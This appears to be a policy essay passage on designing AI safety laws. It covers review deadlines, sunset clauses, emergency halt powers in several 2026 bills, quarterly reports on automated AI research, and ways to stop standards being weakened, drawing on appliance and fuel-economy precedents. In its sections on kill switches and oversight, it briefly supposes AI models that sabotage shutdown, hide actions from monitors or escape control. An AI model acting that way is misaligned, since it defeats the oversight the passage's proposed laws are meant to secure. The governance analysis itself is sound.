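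The reviews have usually been late. The table lists the years in which the EPA decided to change or keep its limits on three pollutants.

| Pollutant | Decisions | Longest gap |
|---|---|---|
| Lead | 1978, 2008, 2016 | 30 years |
| Ozone | 1979, 1993, 1997, 2008, 2015, 2020 | 14 years |
| Particles | 1987, 1997, 2006, 2012, 2020, 2024 | 10 years |

Ten of the 12 gaps between decisions were longer than five years, although the ozone decision of 2020 was less than three months late.

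Lawsuits forced several of these decisions. The Act lets private citizens sue the EPA for missing a deadline, and a judge can then impose a timetable. In 2004 an environmental group in Missouri, where a lead smelter had contaminated a town, sued over the lead limit. In 2005 the court ordered a review, and in October 2008 the EPA cut the limit by 90%. Court orders also set the timetables for the 1997 particle decision and the 2015 ozone decision.

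A judge can order the agency to decide but can't dictate the decision. In 2020 the EPA kept its yearly limit on fine particles at 12 micrograms per cubic meter, and in 2024, under a different president, it lowered the limit to 9. Frazier describes similar variation in reviews of other federal rules. Nine agencies examined more than 1,300 regulations between 2001 and 2006 and changed very few. A later study of hundreds of reviews at 22 agencies found that 90% led to changes in the rule's text. Frazier infers that legislatures probably make many mistakes too, though agencies may have chosen to review rules they already wanted to change.

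An AI law could copy the deadline and the right to sue, but the lawsuits might be harder to bring. Federal courts hear only plaintiffs who can show that they have suffered an injury or soon will. A family living beside a smelter can show that, but someone who fears that an outdated test will miss a dangerous model may not be able to. A legislature that wants its deadlines met therefore needs a remedy that doesn't depend on a plaintiff.

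### Rules that apply if the agency does nothing

A statute can set a default that takes effect if the agency misses a deadline. In 1984 Congress no longer trusted the EPA to act on hazardous waste, so it amended the waste law to ban the disposal of untreated hazardous waste on land, one group of wastes at a time. The EPA could permit disposal by setting treatment standards for each group. Under these provisions, which lawyers called "hammers", the ban took effect if the EPA missed the deadline for a group.

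The hammers removed the usual reward for delay. A factory with drums of solvent needed the EPA to finish its rule, because without the rule the factory couldn't legally bury the waste. The agency issued the solvent and dioxin standards on 7 November 1986, one day before the ban.

Congress divided most of the remaining wastes into three batches and used a weaker default for the first two. If the EPA missed its deadline for either batch, companies could keep using landfills that met certain technical requirements, as long as they certified that no practical treatment was available. The agency left many wastes in those batches without standards. On 8 May 1990, a complete ban on every listed waste that still lacked a standard was due to replace the weaker default, and the EPA signed the last major rule that day. The threat of a complete ban apparently did much more to make the agency decide than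 the weaker default had.

The speed caused problems. In 1992 a federal appeals court struck down parts of the 1990 rule. The EPA also had to postpone some bans for up to two years because the country had too few treatment plants. A default that nobody can comply with encourages postponements like these, or an emergency vote to repeal it.

The default in the earlier sample clause, which halves the compute threshold if the regulator misses its deadline, is closer to the milder version. It extends the law to more developers but doesn't stop anyone from working. A legislature could add a harsher second step that bars developers from releasing a more capable model if the regulator is still late six months later. This would give the largest developers a strong reason to want the review finished. It would also let a hostile official stop releases by doing nothing, so the second step should end as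 soon as the regulator decides, and a court should be able to order a decision within days.

Statutory defaults have a legal advantage in the United States. Congress writes the default itself, so a developer can't argue that an agency lacked the power to impose it.

### Reviews that follow events

A scheduled review happens even when nobody has noticed a problem, and developers can prepare for it. But if a new training method appears a month after the review, the regulator may do nothing about it for most of the cycle. A review triggered by an event can happen when it is needed, provided someone notices the event and admits that it qualifies as a trigger.

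ARI would use scheduled reviews as the main way to examine developers, and an incident report or a whistleblower could prompt an extra examination. Examiners would also have to report immediately any imminent risk of severe harm that neither the federal standards nor the developer's own framework covered. The same reports could bring forward a review of the rules.

The table sketches a schedule for the model statute.

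| Provision | Regular review | Event that brings it forward | If the regulator is late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Every year | A model below the threshold exceeds a capability threshold | The threshold halves |
| Tests and safeguards | Every six months | A serious incident, or most leading models reaching top scores | A pass on a worn-out test stops counting |
| List of risks | Every two years | An incident of a kind that the list omits | The independent adviser sends its own proposal to the legislature |
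| Long-term risk limit | Every ten years, by the legislature | None | The limit stays the same |

The regulator should have to finish an early review within a fixed time, such as 60 days, and limit it to the provision that the event concerns. Otherwise a single incident could reopen every rule. Frequent reviews give companies more opportunities to lobby and leave staff less time to examine models, so the six-month review of tests should be a technical check, with a full rewrite only when a test has stopped working.

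Frazier cites the economist Joseph Aldy's suggestion that an agency explain in each important new rule how it will later judge whether the rule works. For an AI test, the regulator could predict which models would pass and which incidents should become rarer. Later officials would then find it harder to pick a measure that made the rule look good or bad.

### Laws that expire

A sunset clause makes a review more consequential, because the law lapses unless the legislature renews it. ARI's whole plan would sunset nine years after enactment. ARI would spread reviews of the plan's separate functions over the later years, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, would examine each function before the end date.

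Frazier supports sunset clauses because old rules often outlast their purpose. American truckers must put warning triangles behind a stopped truck. A driverless truck has nobody to do this, but the rule remains, and some unions want to keep it. An end date would shift the burden of winning a vote from the rule's critics to its supporters. He acknowledges that sunsets often disappoint. Legislators may promise a serious evaluation to win votes and then renew the law without one, and a vague end date leaves companies unsure how much to spend on compliance.

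Sunsets also make it harder to keep a standard in place for the long term. Suppose Congress has an 80% chance of renewing a law each time it expires. A law with a nine-year sunset needs two renewals to last 27 years, so its chance of lasting that long is 0.8², or 64%. With a three-year sunset it needs eight renewals, and the chance falls to 17%. The 80% is invented, but a Congress that passes few laws could easily let a safety duty lapse without voting against it.

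An expiring provision has a different effect when it limits regulation. In 2025 Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, objected that AI could fundamentally change the world within two years and that in ten "all bets are off", according to Quartz's *Anthropic's CEO has a problem with the GOP's push*. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, Broadband Breakfast reported.

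The House discussion draft of June 2026 instead proposed a provision that would expire after three years unless Congress renewed it. The provision would have overridden state laws on how developers build models, including a California law that requires them to publish summaries of their training data. According to Saxena, states could still have regulated how people use AI, and their general privacy and civil rights laws would have stayed in force.

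Three years was still too long for many state politicians. *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the override, partly because they expected technology companies to use it in court against state laws. One of them, the Utah Republican Doug Fiefia, said, "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (quoted in Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). At the same event, Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, argued that conflicting state rules are especially costly for small companies and could drive some services out of a state.

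The FRONTIER Act covers fewer subjects than the draft, but its override of state law has no end date. Under the bill as introduced, a state that noticed a new catastrophic risk in 2035 couldn't make developers disclose it unless Congress changed the law. Trahan's revision spares state laws that are more protective, but someone would have to judge which ones are, and that isn't always obvious. For example, one law might require reports of five kinds of incident within 72 hours, and another might require reports of three kinds within 24 hours.

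Drafters who combine these provisions need to check what happens if one lapses first. If the federal safety duties expired after nine years but the override of state law was permanent, nobody could regulate the covered subjects until Congress acted. The override should therefore end no later than the federal duties do. The safest option is to put a sunset on the override alone and make the basic safety duty permanent. Congress would then have to keep showing that federal rules work well enough to justify displacing state laws. If it did nothing, the override would lapse and the public would have both federal and state protections.

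### Halting a model between reviews

Even a yearly review won't help if testers discover a dangerous model the day after the review ends. Two bills introduced on 23 July 2026 would let officials halt such a model: the FRONTIER Act and the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), from the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran. ARI's blueprint and Anthropic's draft also include emergency powers, but Anthropic's would require the government to go to a judge first, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

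| Proposal | Who acts | Evidence | How long | Court control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARI blueprint | Senior officials in offices named in the statute | Present or imminent severe harm | 72 hours, or longer if the government asks a court in time | A court must approve an extension, on substantial evidence |
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | An imminent catastrophic risk | Up to 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 days | No review of the first order until a final one replaces it, except for constitutional claims |
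| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | A serious incident that has already happened | No limit | An appeals court, if the company petitions within 60 days |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | An imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Published summaries mention no limit | A judge must agree before anything stops |

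Suppose an outside evaluator finds that a released model can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, and that several users seem to be trying. Under the FRONTIER Act, a licensed verifier would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model the same day. Under ARI's plan, an official could act just as quickly but would have to ask a court for an extension within the next 72 hours. Under Anthropic's draft, the evaluator would also have 72 hours to report, but the model would stay available until a judge had heard the government's case and agreed. The Kill Switch Act would probably not allow an order yet, because nobody has been hurt and nobody has lost control of the model.

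#### The FRONTIER Act

The Secretary can issue the first order after a preliminary determination. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too imminent. It then has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. A final order requires a written finding with supporting facts, and each renewal requires a new finding. The order also covers modified versions of the model and, by default, later models trained in substantial part on its outputs, so a developer couldn't escape the order by distilling the model into a new one.

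The main objection is that a president who wanted to punish a company could have its main product suspended for six weeks. No court can lift the order in the first 45 days except on a constitutional claim, and the hearing takes place before the Secretary or an officer the Secretary chooses. The bill offers some protection. The Secretary has to show adequate evidence at the hearing and can't issue a second provisional order on the same facts, and Congress must receive a copy of the order within three days. But the duty to publish applies only to final orders, so the public might not see the reasons for a mistaken order that lapsed.

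Others think the power is too narrow. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that developers must report a model that escapes its controls even if it harms nobody, while the government can act only on much larger events. If a test model broke out of its computer network, the developer might have to report it, but the Secretary might be unable to issue an order without connecting the escape to an imminent risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage.

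The Secretary would also need good technical advice. The bill makes the Under Secretary for AI Security responsible for providing it, but that official would also write the rules, review the thresholds, read incident reports and license verifiers. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticizes how little the bill does to set up the Under Secretary's office. The Secretary has to consult the Under Secretary but may ignore the advice.

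#### The AI Kill Switch Act

This bill requires large companies to be able to shut their models down, which the FRONTIER Act doesn't do explicitly. The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to verify, for example by inspection, that a company had carried out an order. The bill would cover incidents in which a model's unintended conduct killed at least ten people or caused $100 million in economic damage. It would also cover incidents in which a model sabotaged a lawful shutdown, hid its actions from a monitoring system or escaped control, even if nobody was harmed.

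Its weakness is that officials must wait for one of these incidents. By then a virus might be spreading, and switching off the model that helped make it would not stop it. The bill contains no end date and no test for when an order should end. A company can ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order stays in force, and if the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request counts as refused. This default favors the government. Under ARI's, orders lapse if the court doesn't rule within a fixed period.

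TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the problem of shutting down a model that businesses depend on. A sudden shutdown could disrupt a hospital or a power company that had built the model into its systems. Under the bill, the Secretary would consider gentler measures when writing the shutdown rules, such as slowing a model down, disabling one capability or moving users to an earlier version. A drafter could go further and require developers to keep a safe earlier version ready.

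The FRONTIER Act and the Kill Switch Act might conflict if Congress passed both unchanged. A section of the FRONTIER Act would make that act's procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Another law could override that section only by expressly mentioning it, and the Kill Switch Act doesn't.

#### Anthropic's draft

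Anthropic's draft bill would require the Commerce Department to go to court before shutting down a model, even if the department had found an imminent risk, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. The risk would have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model that evades its developer's control. No other federal agency could halt a model.

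Anthropic has a direct interest in this. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, the company stopped access to two of its models on 12 June 2026 because of American export controls and restored it on 1 July, the day after the government lifted the restrictions. ARI complains more generally that the Trump administration regularly blocks releases using criteria it hasn't specified. A law with clear grounds for intervention and a role for a judge would protect developers from such pressure. The FRONTIER Act's exclusivity clause gives weaker protection, because officials might still be able to use export controls by citing another reason, such as foreign access to a model.

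Going through a court would delay the response to a real emergency. A judge can act within hours, but only after the government has assembled evidence about a technology that few judges know well. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*. Baker Botts notes that no incident disclosed so far has caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. The power could still have been useful, because the test is what a model could soon do, and a harmless escape might be evidence that the next one would be much worse.

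ARI's procedure is the best compromise of the four. An official can stop the model immediately, and the government must then file its request with a court within 72 hours. The order stays in force while the court considers the request, but the blueprint sets no deadline for the court's decision. A statute would need one, and two or three weeks would give both sides time to test the model without letting an unproven claim keep it off the market for months.

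For open-weight models, any of these orders would have to come before release, because nobody can recall published weights.

### Early warning from automated research

Emergency powers and early reviews work only if officials learn about a change in time. Automation of AI research is the change most likely to outpace a review cycle, and companies can expand it internally without releasing anything. ARI would therefore require each covered developer to file a confidential report every three months on how far it has automated its research. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, it grows about 1.7-fold between reports, compared with 8-fold between yearly reviews.

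ARI borrowed the design from American securities law, under which public companies file quarterly accounts and announce important events in between. An AI developer would have four business days after discovering a material change in automation to report it. Developers would mainly report figures an auditor can check, such as the share of computing power that goes to autonomous work. Estimates of how many researchers the AI replaces would only be a supplement, because a developer could easily adjust the assumptions behind them.

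Each report would also describe human oversight, including the share of the AI's autonomous outputs that a person examines. Suppose an AI makes ten harmful changes to a training program, and staff examine a random 5% of all changes. Their chance of seeing at least one of the ten is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. If they examined 40% of changes, it would be over 99%. If a company kept the same staff while its AI produced eight times as many changes, the share examined would fall from 40% to 5%, and its quarterly figures would show the drop before anything went wrong.

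The reports would also help settle whether automated research will accelerate without limit, as some researchers expect, or stall, as others do. ARI notes that the evidence is currently held by companies that have reasons to keep it private. The government would publish combined figures each year, and no developer would face a penalty merely for a truthful report. Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act would also add disclosure and audits of automated research, according to the Politico report that Lau and colleagues summarize.

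ARI would let findings from these reports tighten a developer's reporting duties and inform the next cycle of standards. But if the reports show that the standards are already out of date, waiting for the next cycle leaves outdated standards in force. The statute could require an early review whenever a developer's share of human-checked outputs falls by half within a year. Developers might keep the share up by having staff approve thousands of trivial changes, so the regulator would need to count only changes that affect a model's training, safeguards or monitoring.

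## Protecting the long-term standard from being weakened

An early review that lets a regulator tighten a rule also gives companies another chance to ask for it to be loosened. Drafters can make loosening a standard slower, more public and more difficult, but they can't rule it out, because a later legislature can repeal the standard.

### One legislature can't bind the next

The law that united Great Britain and Ireland in 1800 also joined their established churches, supposedly forever, but Parliament separated them in 1869. The US Supreme Court stated the American version of the principle that one legislature can't bind the next in 1879, when it said that every legislature has the same power as those before it. In *Temporal Limits on the Legislative Mandate*, Eule (1987) explains this principle by treating legislators as agents whom voters hire for a limited term, and who can't bind the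 voters after it ends.

In law, entrenchment means trying to stop later legislatures from repealing a law in the ordinary way. Posner and Vermeule (2002), in *Legislative Entrenchment*, argue that American courts should allow it because the Constitution doesn't forbid it and legislatures already bind their successors by borrowing money, signing contracts and selling land. Eule accepts that legislatures limit their successors in practice. For example, if Congress refuses to fund a weapon for several years, a later Congress can reverse the decision but can't get the weapon at once.

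Roberts and Chemerinsky (2003) reply in *Entrenchment of Ordinary Legislation* that the practice would let politicians keep power that voters had taken from them. In *Symmetric Entrenchment* (2003), McGinnis and Rappaport object mainly that an entrenched law could be easier to pass than to repeal. A party with 51 of 100 votes could pass a law that takes 67 to repeal, and would have a strong reason to do so just before losing an election. McGinnis and Rappaport would accept a law that is hard to repeal only if it was equally hard to pass. Whoever is right, someone drafting an AI safety law can't count on a court to enforce a clause that makes it hard to repeal.

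Some ordinary laws are very hard to repeal. Levinson and Sachs (2015) argue in *Political Entrenchment and Public Law* that lawyers pay too much attention to formal barriers to repeal, because a policy can also last by changing who benefits from it and how strong its defenders are. For example, American workers pay a payroll tax towards their Social Security pensions, so tens of millions of voters feel they have already paid for their benefits. Congress could abolish the program by an ordinary majority, but hardly anyone proposes it.

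### Harder to loosen than to tighten

Lazarus (2010), in *Super Wicked Problems and Climate Change*, accepts that Congress can't bind its successors, but wants procedures that make a climate law easy to strengthen and hard, though never impossible, to relax. He expects companies facing immediate costs to press constantly for a weaker law, while the people it protects are scattered or not yet born. A law that is equally easy to change in either direction would therefore tend to get weaker.

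One of Lazarus's procedures would forbid Congress from considering a relaxation until a designated body had analyzed its effect on the law's goals. A later Congress could drop this requirement by majority vote, but it would have to do so openly. Another procedure, a rule of interpretation, would make any relaxation lapse after a set number of years unless Congress expressly made it permanent. Lazarus would also protect parts of the program from the yearly budget process, where a narrow interest can weaken a law with little debate.

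The usual objection to such restraints is that past generations shouldn't bind later ones. Lazarus answers that American law already contains many of them, and that restraints in climate law would give later generations more choices, since an unstable climate would leave them fewer. The second answer applies to AI only if the danger is real and hard to reverse. Someone who expects frontier models to be mostly harmless could say that the law itself reduces choices by delaying useful products.

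The House passed a large climate bill in 2009, but the Senate never did, so nobody has tested his procedures together. One of them would limit the president's power to dismiss the officials in charge. Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, that limit is almost certainly unconstitutional for an agency that makes binding rules.

### Constitutions and treaties

A constitutional rule gives the strongest protection. Amending the US Constitution takes two-thirds of both houses of Congress and 38 of the 50 states, so a safety standard in its text would be extremely hard to remove, but equally hard to add. Perez (2022), in *Extra-Constitutional Commitment Mechanisms*, names AI safety as a problem that needs cooperation between generations, but says constitutional protection uses up scarce political support, can still fail, and doesn't cover risks that cross borders.

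Putting a rule in a constitution may not protect it from being weakened. Germany put a limit on federal borrowing into its constitution in 2009, but in March 2025 two-thirds of both chambers voted to exempt most defense spending. If a rule is too hard to change, people may ignore it. Changing the Articles of Confederation, the first American constitution, required the consent of all 13 states, so the delegates who met in Philadelphia in 1787 wrote a new constitution with its own rules for approval.

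Lazarus suggests stating in the domestic law that it fulfills a treaty, so that a government that weakens the law also breaks a promise to other countries. But treaties can be easy to leave. The United States has left the Paris climate agreement twice, in 2020 and 2026, each time on a president's decision. Countries would be more likely to stay in an AI treaty if leaving meant losing benefits such as access to other members' chips or test results.

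### A no-weakening rule for appliances

A legislature can bind a regulator much more tightly than it can bind itself. A no-weakening rule lets a regulator tighten a standard but not loosen it, and American law has had one for household appliances since 1987. According to the Second Circuit's opinion in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Abraham* (2004), Congress began with voluntary efficiency targets in 1975 and ordered mandatory standards in 1978. By 1983 the Department of Energy had decided that none of nine priority products needed a standard, but a court rejected its reasoning. Environmentalists and manufacturers then agreed on the bill that became the 1987 law, which set the first numerical standards by statute, required the department to review them, and barred it from lowering the required efficiency.

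The *Abraham* case concerned central air conditioners. Their efficiency rating, called SEER, is the cooling they deliver over a season divided by the electricity they use. Congress had set the minimum at 10 for most units. On 22 January 2001 the department published a new minimum of 13, which manufacturers had to meet from 2006. A unit rated 13 uses 23% less electricity than one rated 10 for the same cooling. Eleven days later, under a new president, the department postponed the rule's official effective date. In April it suspended the rule indefinitely, and in May 2002 it lowered the new minimum from 13 to 12, which reduces electricity use by 17% compared with a unit rated 10.

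Consumer groups and ten states, among others, sued. The department argued that it could still change a standard until the rule's effective date had passed and it had finished any reconsideration. Because it controlled the timing of both, it could have postponed the ban on weakening standards indefinitely. In January 2004 the Second Circuit held that the ban applies once the department publishes a standard, even if manufacturers have years to comply, so the standard of 13 stood.

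An AI statute should state when its no-weakening rule begins to protect a safeguard. If the rule applied only once developers had to use the safeguard, a new administration could cancel every safeguard its predecessor had published but not yet made mandatory.

### Ways around the rule

In May 2025 the department announced plans to eliminate or reduce 47 regulations, most of them appliance standards. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Energy Efficiency Standards Program* (2025) describes its arguments. The department claims that the rule protects only the numbers Congress wrote, so it may undo anything it added itself. It also claims that the rule doesn't cover products the department added to the program, or some limits on water use. It proposed to withdraw some products from the program altogether. The Congressional Research Service thinks the first argument conflicts with *Abraham*,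 but finds some support for the water argument in another court's decision.

Sixteen months later, the department had not finished rescinding any of the 17 product standards it had proposed to rescind, according to an efficiency advocate quoted in The Western Journal's *Biden's DOE Set Invasive Rules Over Your Stove, Furnace, and Washer*. In November 2026, *DOE Energy Efficiency Rollbacks Portend Clashes With States* (Lev, Hodges and Neal, 2026) still described the cutbacks as under consideration. Limits on carbon dioxide from power plants, which have no such protection, have changed much more. The EPA issued rules in 2015, replaced them in 2019 and again in 2024, and repealed much of the latest version in September 2026 (Mondaq, *EPA Partially Repeals Power Plant Carbon Rules*, 2026). Court rulings caused some of those changes, so the comparison only suggests that the appliance rule made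 a difference.

Opponents have had more success in court. Gas associations challenged 2023 standards for furnaces and commercial water heaters, and lost in November 2025. In April 2026 the government switched sides and agreed that the standards rested on too narrow a reading of the law. The Supreme Court set the decision aside in June and told the lower court to reconsider in light of the government's new position, as the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) explains. In August the Fifth Circuit granted several states' challenge to standards for stoves. A regulator barred from loosening a standard can still decline to defend it, so an AI statute should let states and other interested parties defend a standard when the government won't.

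The department can also decline to enforce a standard. In May 2026 it said it wouldn't seek penalties under the water heater rule for equipment made before October 2027, according to The Western Journal.

Finally, Congress can change the rule itself. In February 2026 the House passed H.R. 4626, which EIN Presswire's *The Republican Recap* (2026) presents as protecting consumer choice. Consumer Reports warned in *Ahead of House Vote, Consumer Groups Warn H.R. 4626 Threatens Consumer Savings* that the bill would give the department new power to remove existing standards. A Senate bill from Mike Lee, introduced in August without cosponsors, would void the furnace and water heater standards. An advocate quoted in Dalban's *A New Bill Could Help Obstruct Future Energy Efficiency Standards* (2026) said it would make new standards "essentially impossible". Both bills will lapse in January 2027 unless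 Congress passes them first.

People who want weaker rules also want to entrench them. In July 2026, the Department of Energy's *Trump Administration Moves to Permanently End Green New Scam Appliance Mandates* announced a change to the procedure for writing standards. But the department could reverse that change in the same way under a later administration.

### When the protected standard is wrong

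A no-weakening rule also makes some mistakes permanent, because the regulator can't loosen a standard it has set too strictly. Suppose the right level never changes and the regulator makes an unbiased estimate of it once a year, with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 0.3 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about two. If the regulator can both tighten and loosen the standard, the standard will be too strict about as often as it is too lenient. If the regulator can only tighten it, the strictest estimate so far stays in force. The largest of ten such errors averages 1.54 standard deviations, so after ten reviews the standard would be too strict by an average of 0.3 × 1.54 = 0.46 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 2.9.

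A careful regulator would anticipate this and tighten less often, leaving somewhat less protection in the meantime. This is a strong reason not to apply a no-weakening rule to a compute threshold, since the right threshold could rise or fall.

The Department of Energy similarly argues that an appliance standard might make economic sense when it is published but not later. Legal Planet's *No, DOE, You Can’t Roll Back Product Efficiency Standards* (2025) replies that companies work harder to find cheap ways to comply when they can't lobby for a lower standard. It adds that appliance standards have become easier to meet over time. If a standard was wrong from the start, the appliance law lets a challenger ask a court to review it, but only within 60 days, and errors in an AI standard might take years to appear.

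ARI proposes that federal AI standards never fall below a level already set, although the regulator could relax a technical requirement if safety science improves and the public's safety margin doesn't shrink. How well this proposal works depends on how that margin is defined, and the blueprint doesn't define it.

The earlier safety case's total of 0.0001 expected catastrophes a year depended partly on safeguards that fail once in 1,000 attempts and on a 1 in 100 chance that a group with the model's help causes a catastrophe. If the margin means the strength of the safeguards, the regulator can accept a different filter that blocks as many attacks, but never a weaker one, even if the model turns out to be of little use to attackers.

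If the margin means the expected number of catastrophes, the regulator can correct that mistake. Suppose new evidence shows that a group with help has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. The safeguards could then fail ten times as often, once in 100 attempts, and the expected number of catastrophes would stay at 0.0001. If the chance is 1 in 10, the same rule would require safeguards ten times stronger. The second definition is therefore better, but a lenient regulator could abuse it by choosing a more optimistic estimate of that chance, loosening the safeguards, and claiming that the margin hadn't changed.

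A drafter could close most of this gap by requiring an independent measurement office to confirm the estimate before any relaxation. The relaxation could also lapse after three years unless new tests supported it, as in Lazarus's rule of interpretation.

ARI would separately prevent developers from deploying systems that show "previously prohibited behavior". It makes no exceptions, so if the regulator banned a behavior that proved harmless, the ban would last until Congress lifted it or the nine-year plan ended. Lee's appliance bill, by contrast, would allow a weaker standard on "clear and convincing evidence" that it is necessary for certain reasons, one of which, according to The Western Journal, is to keep out foreign competitors. An AI law could require equally strong evidence, but should accept only evidence about safety, because developers could otherwise always cite competition from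 China to justify a weaker standard.

### Lawsuits, published reasons and people who depend on the law

A no-weakening rule does little unless someone can enforce it. The appliance statute lets anyone a rule would harm challenge it in an appeals court, and in *Abraham* the harm was a higher electricity bill. Few members of the public could show an injury under an AI law, so competing developers may be the best plaintiffs. If one developer has spent $50 million on a safeguard and the regulator excuses a competitor from it, the developer that paid has lost money.

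Requiring a government to publish its reasons for weakening the standard is a less effective safeguard, because a determined government can publish bad reasons. The requirement helps most when the analysis must be published before the vote, since publishing it afterward can only embarrass people.

The least formal protection comes from companies and professions that depend on the law. Lazarus proposed creating such a group by distributing the revenue from selling emission permits, since recipients would resist losing the money. An AI law's natural defenders would be auditors, testers, insurers, and developers that have already paid to comply.

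The last group exists only after the money is spent. Beveridge & Diamond's *Coalition of U.S. States and Cities Lays Groundwork for Legal Challenge* notes that businesses may defend the appliance rollback where standards are recent and they have not yet paid most of the costs. Drafters can therefore gain support by having some duties start early, even if others start later. But auditors would defend an audit requirement just as firmly whether or not the audits were useful.

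### Bonds that reward a promise

*Enforcing Far-Future Contracts for Governments*, a LessWrong post, proposes using bonds to protect laws that take effect after a 50-year delay. It follows the earlier post on far-future commitments, whose critics said a later government would break the promise. The government would issue perhaps $1 trillion in bonds that pay inflation-adjusted interest forever. The payments would stop only if the promised law took effect on time, so a later government could get rid of the debt without defaulting by keeping the promise.

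At a real interest rate of 2%, keeping the promise would save $20 billion a year. That is a serious incentive, but the post underestimates what the bonds could cost. If investors expect the law to take effect, they will pay only for the first 50 years of interest. The payments after year 50 are worth (1.02)^−50, or 37%, of the bond's full value, so a government that later broke the promise would have sold the debt for 37% less than it was worth. This loss would be small only at much higher interest rates.

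Commenters objected that a court could declare the bonds contrary to public policy, or that a legislature could cancel them. The author answered that any default would raise the government's borrowing costs, but one commenter doubted that investors would judge normal debt by such a strange bond. In 1935 the US Supreme Court gave each side some support. It held that Congress had no power to cancel a promise to repay bonds in gold, but it awarded the bondholder nothing.

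Bondholders would also earn more if the law never took effect, so the government would be creating a rich group of opponents. And because the debt ends once the law is in force, the bonds would not deter the legislature from repealing it a year later. To deter repeal, payments would have to resume after it, which would make the bonds even harder to price.

### Fuel economy, cars in Europe and the federal deficit

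Congress set the first American fuel-economy standards in the same 1975 act that began the appliance program, but included no rule against weakening them. New cars had to average 27.5 miles per gallon by 1985, and the Department of Transportation could then raise or lower the figure. General Motors and Ford fell short and asked for a lower standard. The department cut it to 26 for 1986 to 1988 and to 26.5 for 1989. Chrysler, which had already paid to comply, opposed the cut. Its head, Lee Iacocca, had fought the 1970 emission limits when he was at Ford.

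The standard returned to 27.5 in 1990 and stayed there for two decades. From 1996 to 2001 Congress used the budget process to forbid the department to work on a higher one, which is the weakness Lazarus had in mind. Later targets changed with the presidency:

| Year | Change | Fleet average, miles per gallon |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Obama administration sets a path | 54.5 by 2025, including credits |
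| 2020 | Trump administration lowers it | About 40 by 2026 |
| 2022 | Biden administration raises it | About 49 by 2026 |
| 2024 | Biden administration extends it | About 50 by 2031 |
| 2025 | Trump administration proposes a cut | About 34.5 by 2031 |

In July 2025 Congress also reduced the fine for missing the standards to zero, so carmakers could ignore whatever number was in force.

In April 2023 the European Union set a more distant target in law, requiring new cars to emit no carbon dioxide from 2035. The law also scheduled a review for 2026, which gave opponents a date to aim for. In 2025, as carmakers complained about Chinese competition and weak demand for electric cars, the EU first let them average their 2025 emissions over three years. On 16 December, less than three years after the law was passed, the Commission proposed lowering the 2035 target from a 100% cut to 90%, with carmakers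 offsetting the rest through low-carbon steel and cleaner fuels. Volvo and Polestar, which had invested heavily in electric cars, had asked it to keep the original target. The proposal still needed the approval of Parliament and the Council.

The Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act of December 1985 set yearly limits on the US federal deficit, falling to zero in 1991. If forecasts put the deficit above a limit, automatic spending cuts would make up the difference. In 1986 the Supreme Court struck down the procedure for ordering the cuts because it relied on an official whom Congress could remove. In 1987 Congress repaired the procedure and also loosened the limits.

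| Fiscal year | Limit set in 1985 | Limit set in 1987 | Actual deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 172 | | 221 |
| 1987 | 144 | | 150 |
| 1988 | 108 | 144 | 155 |
| 1989 | 72 | 136 | 153 |
| 1990 | 36 | 100 | 221 |
| 1991 | 0 | 64 | 269 |

The government exceeded the limit every year. Under the act, cuts depended on forecasts instead of results, so an optimistic forecast in the autumn was enough to avoid them. By 1990, with a recession beginning and failed savings banks to rescue, the law would have required cuts of roughly $85 billion. Congress replaced the deficit limits with caps on spending, which it could control more directly.

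Anthropic's pause pledge was voluntary, but it faced similar pressure. In 2023 the company promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped the pledge and said it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic published the new policy, so transparency alone wasn't enough to preserve the pledge.

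### Why some targets held

The targets that were weakened fastest were usually ones that the people under pressure could loosen on their own. The Department of Transportation could lower the fuel standard, Congress could rewrite its own deficit limits, and Anthropic could revise its own policy. The air conditioner standard survived because only Congress could weaken it. A long delay to the 1970 car standards also required an Act of Congress, and carmakers eventually met most of them. The EU case fits this pattern less well, because the Commission proposed weakening the target even though it couldn't change it alone.

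It also mattered whether the people responsible could control the result. A manufacturer can design a more efficient air conditioner and a laboratory can measure its efficiency, but the deficit depends on recessions and interest rates as well as on Congress. A limit on the probability of an AI catastrophe is more like a limit on the deficit, because meeting it depends on attackers and on estimates that officials can adjust. That favors applying the no-weakening rule to something a tester can measure, such as the share of attacks that get past the safeguards, with an independent check on any change to it.

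Other explanations fit about as well. Efficient air conditioners became cheaper to make, so the industry had less reason to keep fighting. Oil prices collapsed in 1986, which made voters care less about fuel economy. The UK's 2050 target has survived so far, but the parties that promise to abandon it haven't yet had the chance.

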